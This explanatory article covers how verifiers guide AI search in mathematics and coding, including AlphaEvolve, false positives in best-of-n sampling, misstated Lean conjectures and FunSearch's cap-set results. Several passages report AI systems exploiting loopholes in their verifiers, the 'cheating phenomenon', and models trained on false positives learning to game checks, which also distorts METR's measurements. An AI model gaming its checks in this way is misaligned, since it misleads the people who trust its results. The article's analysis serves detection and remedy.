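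The function can return several scores, so users can, for instance, optimise speed and accuracy together. They can also ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as a program's simplicity, and then add the grade to the returned scores or discard candidates that fail. This gives an otherwise exact verifier the weaknesses of a language-model judge. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable queries to cheap language models among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited.

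Users can arrange tests in a cascade, so that a candidate takes a harder test only after doing well on all the easier ones. AlphaEvolve also first runs each candidate at a small scale to catch faulty programs. Suppose a quick test takes a minute, a longer one takes an hour, and the full test takes 100 hours, and that a tenth of the candidates that take each of the first two tests pass it. The average testing time per candidate is then 1 minute, plus a tenth of 60 minutes, plus a hundredth of 6,000 minutes, or 67 minutes instead of 6,000.

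An early test may throw out good candidates. If each of the two early tests loses 5% of them, about 90% reach the full test and the search needs about 11% more samples, which is a small increase compared with the cascade's ninetyfold saving. The cascade would be a bad choice if the best solutions showed their advantage only at full scale, because the early tests would then remove them.

The fewer samples a search needs, the slower its verifier can be. FunSearch draws millions of samples and needs checks of at most 20 minutes on one processor. At 20 minutes each, a million checks take 38 years of processor time. At 100 hours each, they would take more than 11,000 years. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs only thousands of samples, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on each candidate. Five thousand such checks take 57 years of machine time,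 which is comparable to the 38 years for a million FunSearch checks. A better generator therefore makes slower verifiers practical, so the search can attempt problems that would be out of reach if it needed millions of samples.

Elapsed time matters too, because each round has to wait for the previous round's scores. Only about 87 successive 100-hour checks fit in a year, but about 8,700 fit if a hundred machines share each check. Novikov and colleagues note that many evaluations are easy to divide this way. Tasks that need manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope, because no function can return their scores.

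### Why a continuous score beat a count

One of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried is to arrange cylinders so that every two touch. For simplicity, suppose the cylinders are infinitely long and have radius 1. Two cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart and overlap when the axes are closer. An obvious verifier would reject any arrangement with an overlap and otherwise return the number of touching cylinders.

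Almost every arrangement would then score zero, because the axes of two randomly placed cylinders have practically no chance of being exactly 2 apart. Cylinders that miss each other by a millionth would get the same score as cylinders scattered far apart, so the search would have to guess until some of them happened to touch.

Georgiev and colleagues used a continuous score based on the distances, and report that the search was faster and more successful. A simple version takes the difference between each pair's axis distance and 2, squares it, and adds up the squares. For the 21 pairs among seven cylinders, the sum is 5.25 if every pair is off by 0.5, and 0.21 if every pair is off by 0.1. Any small movement in the right direction now lowers the sum, and a computer can calculate which way to move each cylinder. Arrangements with slight overlaps also get a usable score instead of being rejected,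 so the search can pass through them to reach a legal one.

With a continuous score, a sum of 10⁻¹² may mean that an exact arrangement lies very close by, or only that the cylinders almost touch. Settling this takes a separate proof or a rigorous calculation, so it makes sense to use the continuous score to guide the search and an exact check to accept the result. Georgiev and colleagues also found that searches sometimes drift towards stable but trivial solutions, which the verifier must be designed to avoid. They recommend continuous scores only for some problems.

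### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean removes nearly all doubt about whether a proof is valid, but the formal statement being proved may be wrong. *Formal Conjectures* describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures. Contributors have fixed 291 statements that didn't express the intended mathematics. In 252 of these, the person or program translating the problem into Lean made the mistake. In another 23, the source left a convention unstated, and in the remaining 16, the source was wrong.

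Some of these mistakes are very small. One contributor defined polynomials with only odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every i. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its highest power are zero, which is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. In Erdős problem 1054, which asks whether a certain ratio takes arbitrarily large values, a misplaced bracket applied the limit to the claim that the ratio is infinite instead of to the ratio itself.

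Erdős problem 728 shows how a source can misstate a problem. In the collection's first version, the question was whether, for all positive ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n such that a and b are larger than εn, a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!, and a+b exceeds n by more than C·log n. When ε is below 1, a = b = n works for large enough n, because both factorial products are (n!)² and 2n exceeds n + C·log n. The intended question only concerned small ε and also required a+b−n to be at most of the order of log n, which rules this answer out. A proof of the first version would have passed Lean's check without answering the intended question.

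The intended problem has since been solved with AI. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, on 4 January 2026. Two days later, Aristotle produced another formal proof, starting from a response by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The paper counts this as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution found.

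Aristotle had also solved Erdős problem 124 in November 2025. In a discussion that Nguyễn (2025) opened on the Lean community's chat server, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that before anyone got excited, someone should confirm that the formal statement was right and that the problem hadn't already been solved. Bloom replied that Erdős had asked two versions. Aristotle had proved the easier one, which appeared in two obscure problem collections in 1997, and its proof didn't seem to help with the harder one in the original 1996 paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it. The formal statement also mistakenly included an extra assumption, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that the proof didn't use it.

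Sometimes a problem's wording has no single right translation. Part of Erdős problem 741 concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets this share keeps fluctuating as one counts further, so mathematicians distinguish upper density from lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the claim for lower density remains open.

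The error rate looks modest. An audit described in *Formal Conjectures* found that 14 of 100 statements, sampled from those in the collection that weren't open problems, did not match their source. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. At most two had a trivial shortcut.

Even a low rate of misstatement can account for most of the successes on hard problems, though. Suppose 2% of a thousand open statements are accidentally trivial, and a system proves all of those but only 1% of the sound ones. About 20 of its 30 proofs will settle the wrong statement. This fits the maintainers' experience that they mainly find misstated problems when they inspect the results of automated provers.

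DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for Lean proofs, regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in DeepMind's collection, and people use what it finds to improve them. Contributors also add and prove simple statements that should obviously be true of a new definition, such as that a known example satisfies it. Test statements and basic facts about definitions make up 36.4% of the collection. *OEIS Open* (2026) reduces the risk of misstated problems by using conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which seldom depend on long chains of definitions. People still have to read the statements, and any proof of an open conjecture in DeepMind's collection triggers a manual check that it settles the intended problem.

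### Verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". A task is verifiable in this sense when everyone agrees on which solutions are good, and when checks take seconds, can run in large numbers at once, closely track solution quality, and rank solutions by how good they are. Such checks make training easier because they let a network learn from many rounds of informative feedback. Wei regards AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check and gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, which has all five properties. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem of that kind within a few years.

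Results on open problems cast doubt on the claim that ease is *proportional* to verifiability. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open conjectures with formal statements in Lean and a budget of $300 per conjecture. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. With further attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000, Astra settled five in all. Lean checks proofs of all 68 in the same way, so verifiability can't be the reason Astra settled those five and not the other 63. The conjectures differ in p, the chance that an attempt finds a proof. Most of the leading models also solve fewer than 10% of HorizonMath's problems, although its checks are automatic.

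Wei has a reasonable reply. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so these conjectures lack the graded score that his fifth property requires, and his prediction concerns the next few years. The failures are also weak evidence that the remaining conjectures are out of reach. Astra completed two to five attempts at most of them, and three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of over 60% per attempt. Two of the five conjectures it settled each had one success in three attempts. But the phrase "possible to solve" makes the law hard to refute, because one can always say that an unsolved problem wasn't possible to solve. The law is more useful as advice about where to try AI than as a forecast of what it will solve.

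Another objection is that how verifiable a task is can depend on the generator. *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026) quotes a paper by the team behind the Qwen models on how to reward coding agents during training. The team concluded that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where "policy" means the model in training. A stronger agent is better at the task, but also at finding gaps between the task and the test. Unit tests, reward models and other stand-ins may therefore work well with a weak generator and fail with a strong one. The objection doesn't apply to the cap set check, which tests the definition itself.

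## When more samples make the chosen answer worse

On a hard problem, a verifier that rarely accepts a wrong answer can still accept more wrong answers than right ones, because nearly all the samples are wrong. Suppose one sample in 10,000 is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct sample and one in 1,000 wrong ones. Out of a million samples, it then accepts about 100 correct answers and about 1,000 wrong ones, so an accepted answer picked at random is right only about 9% of the time.

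If p is the pass probability and f is the false-positive rate, the chance that the verifier accepts a given wrong candidate, then the share of accepted candidates that are right is p/(p + (1−p)f). When p is small, this is close to 1/(1 + f/p), so f has to be small compared with p. Half of the accepted candidates are right if f equals p, and 95% are right if f is about a nineteenth of p. At a pass probability of one in a million, reaching 95% requires a verifier that accepts at most about one in 19 million wrong answers. More samples don't improve the share, because right and wrong acceptances grow in proportion.

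A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If f is 1/1,000 for each, a wrong answer passes both once in a million times, and the share of right answers rises from 9% to 99%. The second check only has to run on the 1,100 or so candidates that passed the first, so it could take 900 times as long per candidate without using more total time than the first.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for a procedure that submits a random accepted candidate, or nothing if the verifier accepts none. Let a be the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that the verifier accepts it, correct or not. After n samples, the procedure submits a correct answer with probability (a/s)·(1−(1−s)ⁿ). The table applies this formula to the example and compares the result with coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct.

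| Samples | Coverage | Right answer submitted, one check | Right answer submitted, two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 9.1% | 99% |

With one check, the success rate levels off at 9.1%, even when the samples almost certainly include a correct one. At 100 samples, false positives barely reduce the success rate because the verifier seldom accepts anything, but an accepted candidate is still wrong ten times out of eleven.

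### Wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected

Verifiers also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests test suites on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and in 35 of 122 problems at least one of them failed. Some of these problems have several right outputs, but the tests accept only one. If a verifier accepts no wrong answers, rejecting half of the right ones only doubles the number of samples needed, and the final answer is just as trustworthy.

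For this reason, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, treat rejecting right answers as the smaller problem. The argument holds exactly only if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. If the verifier in the example also rejected half of the right answers, the share of accepted answers that are right would fall from 9% to just under 5%.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of false positives on two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which they used as the verifier. They counted a program as correct if it also passed a much larger hidden test suite written by later researchers. One HumanEval task, for instance, asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded each number down to a whole number, and it passed because the original tests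 contained only whole numbers.

For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the original tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs and rejected none of the right ones. They rejected none partly because Stroebl and colleagues left out 14 tasks in which programs that passed the hidden tests had failed the original ones. They called a task easy if the model solved it at least half the time. Easy tasks made up 58% of the total and had an average pass probability of 87%. The other 42% were hard tasks, which averaged 13%.

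At these rates, accepted answers get worse as the search goes on, even though each sample is independent of the earlier ones. Programs accepted on the first attempt are right 84% of the time. Most of the easy tasks are then finished, so the second attempt falls mainly on hard ones, and only 58% of its accepted programs are right. The share falls to 42% on the third attempt and then approaches 37%, the figure for hard tasks alone. An answer first accepted on the thousandth attempt is therefore less likely to be right than one accepted on the first.

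One attempt per task gives a right program for 56% of tasks, a wrong but accepted one for 11%, and no accepted program for the remaining third. Unlimited attempts give 72% right and 28% wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, two attempts per task give the best balance with these numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the best number of attempts when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, and found it was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the harm was ten times the good, their theoretical model put the best number at zero for almost every model. The best number varied a good deal between models. The false-positive rate climbed steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only slowly for the Code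 Llama and Command models, for reasons they could not find. HumanEval tasks are short and mostly easy, so these small numbers of attempts may not be the best choice on problems where p is one in 10,000. Even there, if a single answer from a strong model is right more often than the accepted answers of a weak one, no number of samples from the weak model will close the gap. Several of the weaker models were in that position relative to GPT-4o.

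A better generator's mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar used the same hidden tests to measure what share of each model's wrong programs pass the original HumanEval tests. The share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and it closely tracked accuracy across 17 models. The strong model still comes out ahead because it writes fewer wrong programs. If it were right 90% of the time, 97% of its accepted programs would be right, compared with 88% for a weak model that is right 10% of the time. The worst case, which is common in research, is a strong generator on a problem that is too hard for it, where p is tiny and the wrong answers look good.

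Anyone who changes the generator therefore has to measure f again. If the verifier gives scores, its threshold can also be reset for the new generator, but unit tests have no threshold to reset. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from Llama 3.1 8B, but the difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed.

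### Picking the highest score

With a pass/fail verifier, extra samples on a single problem eventually stop raising the chance of submitting a right answer, but they never lower it. Picking the highest-scoring candidate is riskier.

Brown and colleagues found a gap between having a right answer and choosing it on 128 MATH problems, using samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried choosing the most common final answer, the answer a reward model scored highest, and the winner of a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The largest gain was from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more problem out of 128. The small gain is easy to understand for the plain vote, since a right answer that appears five times in 10,000 samples can't win. It is more surprising for the reward model, which ranked high on a benchmark of such models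 and only had to score a handful of right answers above the rest.

Yano and colleagues explain this by comparing the best-scoring right answer with the best-scoring wrong one, since the chosen answer is right only if the right one scores higher. Among n samples, about np are right and n(1−p) are wrong. Suppose the scores of right answers are normally distributed with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Only the second term grows with n, so the group with the larger standard deviation eventually produces the highest score, even if its mean is lower. Wrong answers may well have the larger standard deviation, since they range from nonsense to nearly right.

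If right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, best-of-n improves at first and later gets worse. Setting the two maxima equal gives

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n),

and solving for n gives the turnover point

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread difference of 0.25, the exponent is 1/(2 × 0.0625) = 8, and n* is about 2,980 samples. A spread difference of 0.2 would give about 268,000 samples, and 0.3 would give about 260. A small pilot can't measure the spread difference precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

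The formula also ignores p and uses an approximation that is crude for moderate n. Yano and colleagues present n* as a rough estimate of when the wrong answers catch up. They say it need not be the best number of samples, though the two agreed well in their simulations. The two can also be far apart. If p = 1/2, right answers have mean 1 and spread 1, and wrong answers have mean 0 and spread 1.25, then n* is again 2,980. But 40 samples produce a right choice about 74% of the time, which is close to the best possible, while 3,000 samples do so about 64% of the time and a million about a third of the time.

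This happens because, past a certain point, candidates with higher scores are less likely to be right. In this example, a candidate that scores 2.8 is right 75% of the time, one that scores 5.3 is right half the time, and one that scores 7 is right about 11% of the time. Sampling more raises the winning score, first towards the range where a high score is good evidence and then past it. It is safer to stay well below n*.

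Wrong answers often have the larger spread in scores. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score the samples that Brown and colleagues had collected, 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers had the higher mean in about 89% of the cases they tabulated. In about 71%, right answers had the higher mean but wrong answers had the larger spread, so more samples eventually make the chosen answer worse. Putting the overall figures for MATH and Llama-3-8B-Instruct into the formula gives an n* of about 4 for the reward model RAMO and in the tens of thousands for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. These figures combine many problems, so they are only a rough guide, but the choice of scorer clearly matters more than the choice between 100 and 200 samples.

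Average accuracy can make extra samples look harmless even when they make the chosen answers worse on some problems. With the Skywork model, overall accuracy rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the problems where Yano and colleagues identified a turnover. Some fall is expected on these problems because they are the ones where the scorer fails under search.

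The analysis also explains how a reward model can do well on a benchmark and badly in a search. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, which pairwise comparisons test. Accuracy at 10,000 samples depends on the few highest scores, and pairwise comparisons give very little information about those. Even if right answers win as n grows, the error shrinks only as a power of n, whereas with a perfect verifier it shrinks exponentially.

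### Choosing between more samples and more checking

If the checker is the weak point, an obvious response is to use part of the budget to check each candidate several times. Iyengar tested this by having eight language-model judges check Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to 500 MATH problems and to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Each check called a randomly chosen judge, and a majority vote over several checks decided whether to accept the answer.

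On GPQA, nine calls instead of one raised the share of questions answered correctly by 1.2 points with four samples per question, 3.3 points with 16 and 4.8 points with 64. On the MATH problems, the change was between −0.3 and +0.1 points. The judges on MATH make the same mistakes. They accepted about half of all wrong answers on average, so if they erred independently, about 15% of the wrong answers would have passed at least six of the eight judges, but a third did. The earlier calculation, in which a second check lifted 9% to 99%, assumes independent errors, which a second judge of the same type won't provide.

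More votes help only if they lower the acceptance rate of wrong answers relative to that of right answers. On the MATH problems, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and that of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict most judges already give. On GPQA, where most judges rejected most of the wrong answers, going from one call to nine multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 0.75 and that of right answers by 1.07.

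These comparisons hold the number of samples fixed, but judge calls also use up budget. When each call used as much of the budget as a sample, always making nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best allocation on GPQA and 1.7 points below it on the MATH problems, averaged over a range of budgets. Always making one call scored 2.6 points below the best allocation on GPQA and only 0.1 below it on MATH. The best number of calls for GPQA was therefore usually between one and nine.

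How strict a filter should be also depends on the number of samples. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar had a model estimate the probability that a proposed bug fix was correct. With only one attempt, rejecting every fix below 0.5 reduced the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter threw out good fixes and there were no others to use instead. The best policy used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

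Iyengar concludes that practitioners should choose an allocation by running a pilot on problems with known answers. His method estimates how hard the problems are, how often the verifier errs and how strongly the errors are related, then chooses the allocation with the highest predicted success. In each setting, some version of the method came within 0.8 points of the best allocation in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Iyengar tested his own method, but the failure of the fixed rules is believable without that test. A bigger limitation is that the pilot needs labels, which are easy to get for exam questions. For an open problem, the pilot would have to use similar problems that have already been solved.

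A better scorer can help more than any reallocation. Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many weak verifiers, picked the right answer on 86% to 93% of the MATH problems, against about 81% for selection by judges. But a scorer that works on one kind of question may fail on another. On GPQA, Weaver was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than a single judge call.

### Candidates that exploit the verifier

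So far f has been fixed, but it can rise in a search that learns from its scores. If a generator finds a trick in one out of 100,000 samples, a million independent samples contain about ten such candidates, and someone may notice that they look odd. But a loop that shows the generator its highest-scoring candidates and prompts it for more like them will copy the trick, and soon most of the output may rely on it. This happens because the search selects only by score, and a loophole is often easier to find than a solution. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon" in their study of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems.

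Verifier errors can also affect training, because many reasoning models learn from samples that a verifier accepted. Stroebl and colleagues warn that false positives then enter the training data as examples of good work, and that models trained this way may learn to exploit the verifier. They did not test this.

Exploits can also distort measurements of what a model can do. The organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In June 2026 METR published two figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. With a weak model, a few cheating runs would barely affect the estimate, but here the treatment of cheating matters more than almost any other choice in the measurement.

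### Signs of trouble and remedies

The clearest warning is a score that keeps rising on the verifier guiding the search while results stay flat on an independent check that the search has never used. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the gap they found if they had used the original HumanEval tests both to select programs and to grade them. A held-out check can be a second set of unit tests, different test points for a function, or a simulator that makes different approximations. It loses its value with use. If a team runs it on a thousand finalists and keeps the best one, the check has become part of the selection and the team needs another.

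A pass that comes only after a long run of failures is weaker evidence of a correct answer, because p is probably small and the candidate may be more likely wrong than right. The practitioner can estimate f by running the verifier on many answers known to be wrong, such as answers to a version of the problem that has no solution, and then compare f with the pass rate in the search. If the two rates are similar, most of the accepted candidates are probably wrong. This comparison misses errors from a generator that has learned to produce more convincing wrong answers.

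Reading a few accepted candidates takes little time and is often enough to show what the tests miss. Stroebl and colleagues read ten false positives and found logical errors, unhandled special cases and programs too slow for large inputs, all of which suggest tests to add. For every model they tried, false positives also followed requested rules about naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did. Style is only a hint that a program is correct, since a strong generator can write a wrong program neatly.

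The best remedy, where possible, is an exact check on the chosen answer, whatever score guided the search, as suggested earlier for the touching cylinders. Tests that can give different results on different runs need repeating. Brown and colleagues found two bug reports in SWE-bench Lite where a fix could leave the order of some items to chance, so that it passed the tests only when the order happened to be right.

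Without an exact check, the search should stop early. With a pass/fail verifier, the first accepted candidate is as good a choice as any later one on that problem, so further samples are wasted unless a better check can compare them. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, stopping at the first acceptance matched the success of a fixed plan on a budget 5% to 25% smaller. Moving the saved budget to unsolved problems raised success by about 0.6 points.

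For graded verifiers, Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that works without knowing the right answers. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores seen so far, assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers, and estimates n* from the two. After at least 32 samples, it stops if the number of samples has passed the estimate and the distribution with the lower mean has the larger spread. With a budget of 8,192 samples, the rule saved 21% to 32% of the computation for the four reward models in the full results. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for three of them and rose by 0.7 points for the other.

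The rule reduces the loss of accuracy but doesn't prevent it. On the problems with a turnover, the Skywork model's accuracy at 8,192 samples was 8.6% with the rule and 4.9% without it, compared with about 16% for a budget of 32. The rule also relies on correct answers scoring higher on average than wrong ones. The reverse is true for about 11% of problems, though this would have led to a harmful stop in only about 1.4% of cases. With a labelled pilot, it is simpler to plot accuracy against the number of samples and stop at the peak. The plot should also show each problem separately, because average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on some problems has collapsed.

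## Searching over programs instead of answers (FunSearch)

An exact verifier rejects wrong answers, but the search still fails if the probability of passing is too small. One way to raise that probability is to have a language model write a short program that builds the answer. The verifier then runs the program and scores the result. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (short for "searching in the function space"), published in December 2023, works this way.

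### Why a program can be easier to hit

A 512-point cap in dimension 8 takes 4,096 digits to list, eight for each point. A model that got each digit right 99% of the time would write a particular list correctly about once in 8×10¹⁷ tries. With the same accuracy per token, it would write a particular 300-token program correctly about once in 20 tries. No model assigns 99% probability to each token of a program that nobody has written before, but a shorter description of the same object is still usually much easier to generate correctly.

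Searching over programs only helps if a short description exists. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and for most objects that program is not much shorter than the object itself. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, so they can output fewer than one in 2¹⁵⁰⁰ of the roughly 3¹⁶⁰⁰ candidate sets in dimension 8.

Searching over short programs therefore relies on the good sets being among the few regular ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues expect this to hold often, because most problems people care about have structured solutions. In their best example, a function of about 20 lines, with some fixed code, generates a set of 237,984 strings of 24 digits each. If the best solution to some problem had no such regularity, the search would miss it without anyone knowing.

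### The skeleton

A model that has to write a whole program will spend many samples on routine code and make mistakes in it. FunSearch's users therefore write a fixed program, the skeleton, and leave one function for the model to write. For cap sets, the skeleton is a greedy algorithm, which adds one point at a time and never takes one back:

```
evaluate(n):
    cap = empty set
    for each point x of the n-dimensional grid, highest priority(x, n) first:
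        if x forms no line with two points already in cap:
            add x to cap
    return the number of points in cap

priority(x, n):          # the model rewrites only this function
    return 0
```

The starting function gives every point the same priority, and the code breaks ties by dictionary order. The loop then builds the familiar cap of all points with no coordinate equal to 2, which has 256 points in dimension 8. A better priority function changes the order in which the loop considers points.

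With this design, every priority function that runs without an error produces a valid cap, so the search never wastes a sample on a set that contains a line. The size of the cap also gives a graded score from the first sample on.

The skeleton doesn't rule out any cap in principle, because if a function ranks a given cap's points above all others, the loop returns that cap plus any other points that still fit. Earlier computer searches, by contrast, had restricted the candidates in ways that might have excluded the best ones. The priority function receives only the point, not the points already chosen. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried functions that used both, but got no better results.

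*FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), a post that DeepMind later updated, describes the same division of labour in programming contests that reward the best approximate solution. Human programmers write the backbone of the code, and a language model evolves the function that steers it. In December 2024, DeepMind reported that some of the solutions outperformed those of the top percentile of competitors.

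### The loop, step by step

1. FunSearch keeps ten separate populations of programs, called islands. To build a prompt, it picks an island at random and takes two programs from it. It places the lower-scoring one first, names them priority_v0 and priority_v1, and ends with the empty header of a function called priority_v2. The model continues the text by writing that function. With two programs in the prompt, it can pick up patterns that they share or combine their ideas.

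2. The model writes four versions for each prompt. The main experiments used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 model trained further on code, with no training on the problems themselves. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better but slower one because the method needs so many samples.

3. An evaluator runs each new program in a sandbox, a closed environment that protects the rest of the system. For cap sets, a program gets 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. FunSearch throws out programs that crash, run too long or return something invalid, and scores the others on every input that the user has chosen, such as several dimensions.

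4. Surviving programs go back to the island that supplied the prompt. Programs with identical scores on every input form a cluster. FunSearch picks a cluster with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the cluster's score and T is a temperature that falls from 0.1 towards zero over 30,000 programs and then jumps back. At T = 0.1, one extra point of score multiplies a cluster's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so if the scores go in unscaled, the best clusters supply nearly all the prompts. Within a cluster, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

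5. Every four hours, FunSearch deletes the five islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each of them with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. A population can get stuck when no small change improves its programs, and the resets give its place to a more promising line of search.

### Results on cap sets

In dimensions 3 to 7, FunSearch matched the largest known caps, which have 9, 20, 45, 112 and 236 points. In dimension 8 it found a cap of 512 points, beating the previous best of 496, which came from a complicated way of combining smaller caps. Only 4 of 140 runs (about 3%) reached 512. At that rate, a success takes 35 runs on average, and a 95% chance of at least one takes about 100. With only four successes, these estimates are reliable only to within a factor of two or so.

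Repeating the experiment with a newer model might not give a fair estimate either. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which presents a new implementation of the method, warns that the record program may be in the training data of any model trained after FunSearch's publication.

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest caps grow with the dimension than about any single record. This growth rate is called the capacity, the number C such that the largest cap in dimension n has roughly Cⁿ points when n is large. Any cap in dimension n gives a lower bound on C, equal to the nth root of the cap's size, because combining every point of one cap with every point of another produces a cap in a higher dimension. The new 512-point cap in dimension 8 gives a bound of 2.181, which does not improve on the 2.195 from the older 112-point cap in dimension 6.

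Better bounds come from admissible sets, which specify how to combine small caps into large ones. An admissible set is a collection of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s. In the kind FunSearch searched for, every string has length n and w non-zero digits, and no two strings have their non-zero digits in the same set of places. For any three strings, there must also be a place where their digits are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and one non-zero digit. A set with a string for every possible choice of w places is full-size, written I(n,w), and a partial one is written A(n,w).

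FunSearch evolved a priority function for these strings as well. In 2022, the mathematician Fred Tyrrell raised the lower bound on the capacity to 2.2180 with an I(11,7). FunSearch's I(12,7) gave 2.2184, its I(15,10) gave 2.2194, and a partial A(24,17) with 237,984 strings gave 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years, but note that the new lower bound is still far from the upper bound of 2.756.

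*X-evolve* (2025) has since raised the record to 2.2203 by using language models to search for larger admissible sets. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, proved that no single cap gives the best possible growth rate through products alone, though their construction would improve the record only in the 452nd decimal place. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, reports that E. Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175, and Lu claims a new one above 2.2292.

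Lu, an independent researcher, makes the claim in a preprint, and it relies on a long computer-checked calculation. If it holds, its improvement over FunSearch's bound is about four times FunSearch's improvement over Tyrrell's. Lu attributes the gain to a construction whose small building blocks may contain lines, which earlier constructions didn't allow. FunSearch and *X-evolve* searched within a framework that people had already worked out, so neither could have found a construction outside it, however many samples they drew.

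FunSearch also improved some bounds on related problems. One is how much information can be sent without error over a noisy channel where each symbol can be confused with its neighbours on a ring. For a ring of 11 symbols and messages four symbols long, FunSearch found 754 messages that can't be confused with each other, up from the previous best of 748. For a ring of seven symbols, it only matched the best known result.

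### How people used a program to narrow the search

FunSearch improved on 2.2184 and reached 2.2202 with help from people who read its code. After it found a full-size I(12,7), Romera-Paredes and colleagues wanted to understand the priority function, so they ran FunSearch again on that function with a slightly different score. The new score was the size of the set minus a millionth of a point for every string that the loop had to leave out even though it ranked above some member of the set. They hoped a function that described the set more directly, with less help from the loop, would be easier to read. The result was longer than the original, but the pattern was clearer.

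The function used a digit's position i only through its remainder after division by 4. It compared each digit only with those four and eight places before it, wrapping around at the end of the string. The 12 positions therefore fell into four groups of three, such as positions 0, 4 and 8. Rotating the three digits within a group didn't change a string's priority.

The researchers confirmed that the whole set had the same symmetry, which wasn't guaranteed because the greedy loop might have accepted one rotation of a string and rejected another. Three of the five runs on I(12,7) found a full-size set, and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of the full-size sets for that problem are. Three of these sets picked at random would all be symmetric less than once in a million tries, so the preference must have come from the way FunSearch searches. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute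 it to symmetric solutions taking less information to specify, and to patterns the model learned from human code.

They then guessed that large symmetric sets might exist for other lengths, and rewrote the skeleton to look only for those. In the new skeleton, each group of three digits takes one of seven patterns, and the code adds the rotations automatically. For strings of length 24 with 17 non-zero digits, this cuts the work for each program tested from ranking about 45 billion strings to going through at most 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, combinations of patterns.

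In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Alex Novikov of the FunSearch team says that searching this smaller space quickly led to much larger admissible sets. All 15 runs on I(12,7), I(15,10) and A(24,17) beat the earlier bound of 2.2180. The restriction could have hurt the search if the best sets were asymmetric, and nobody has shown that they aren't.

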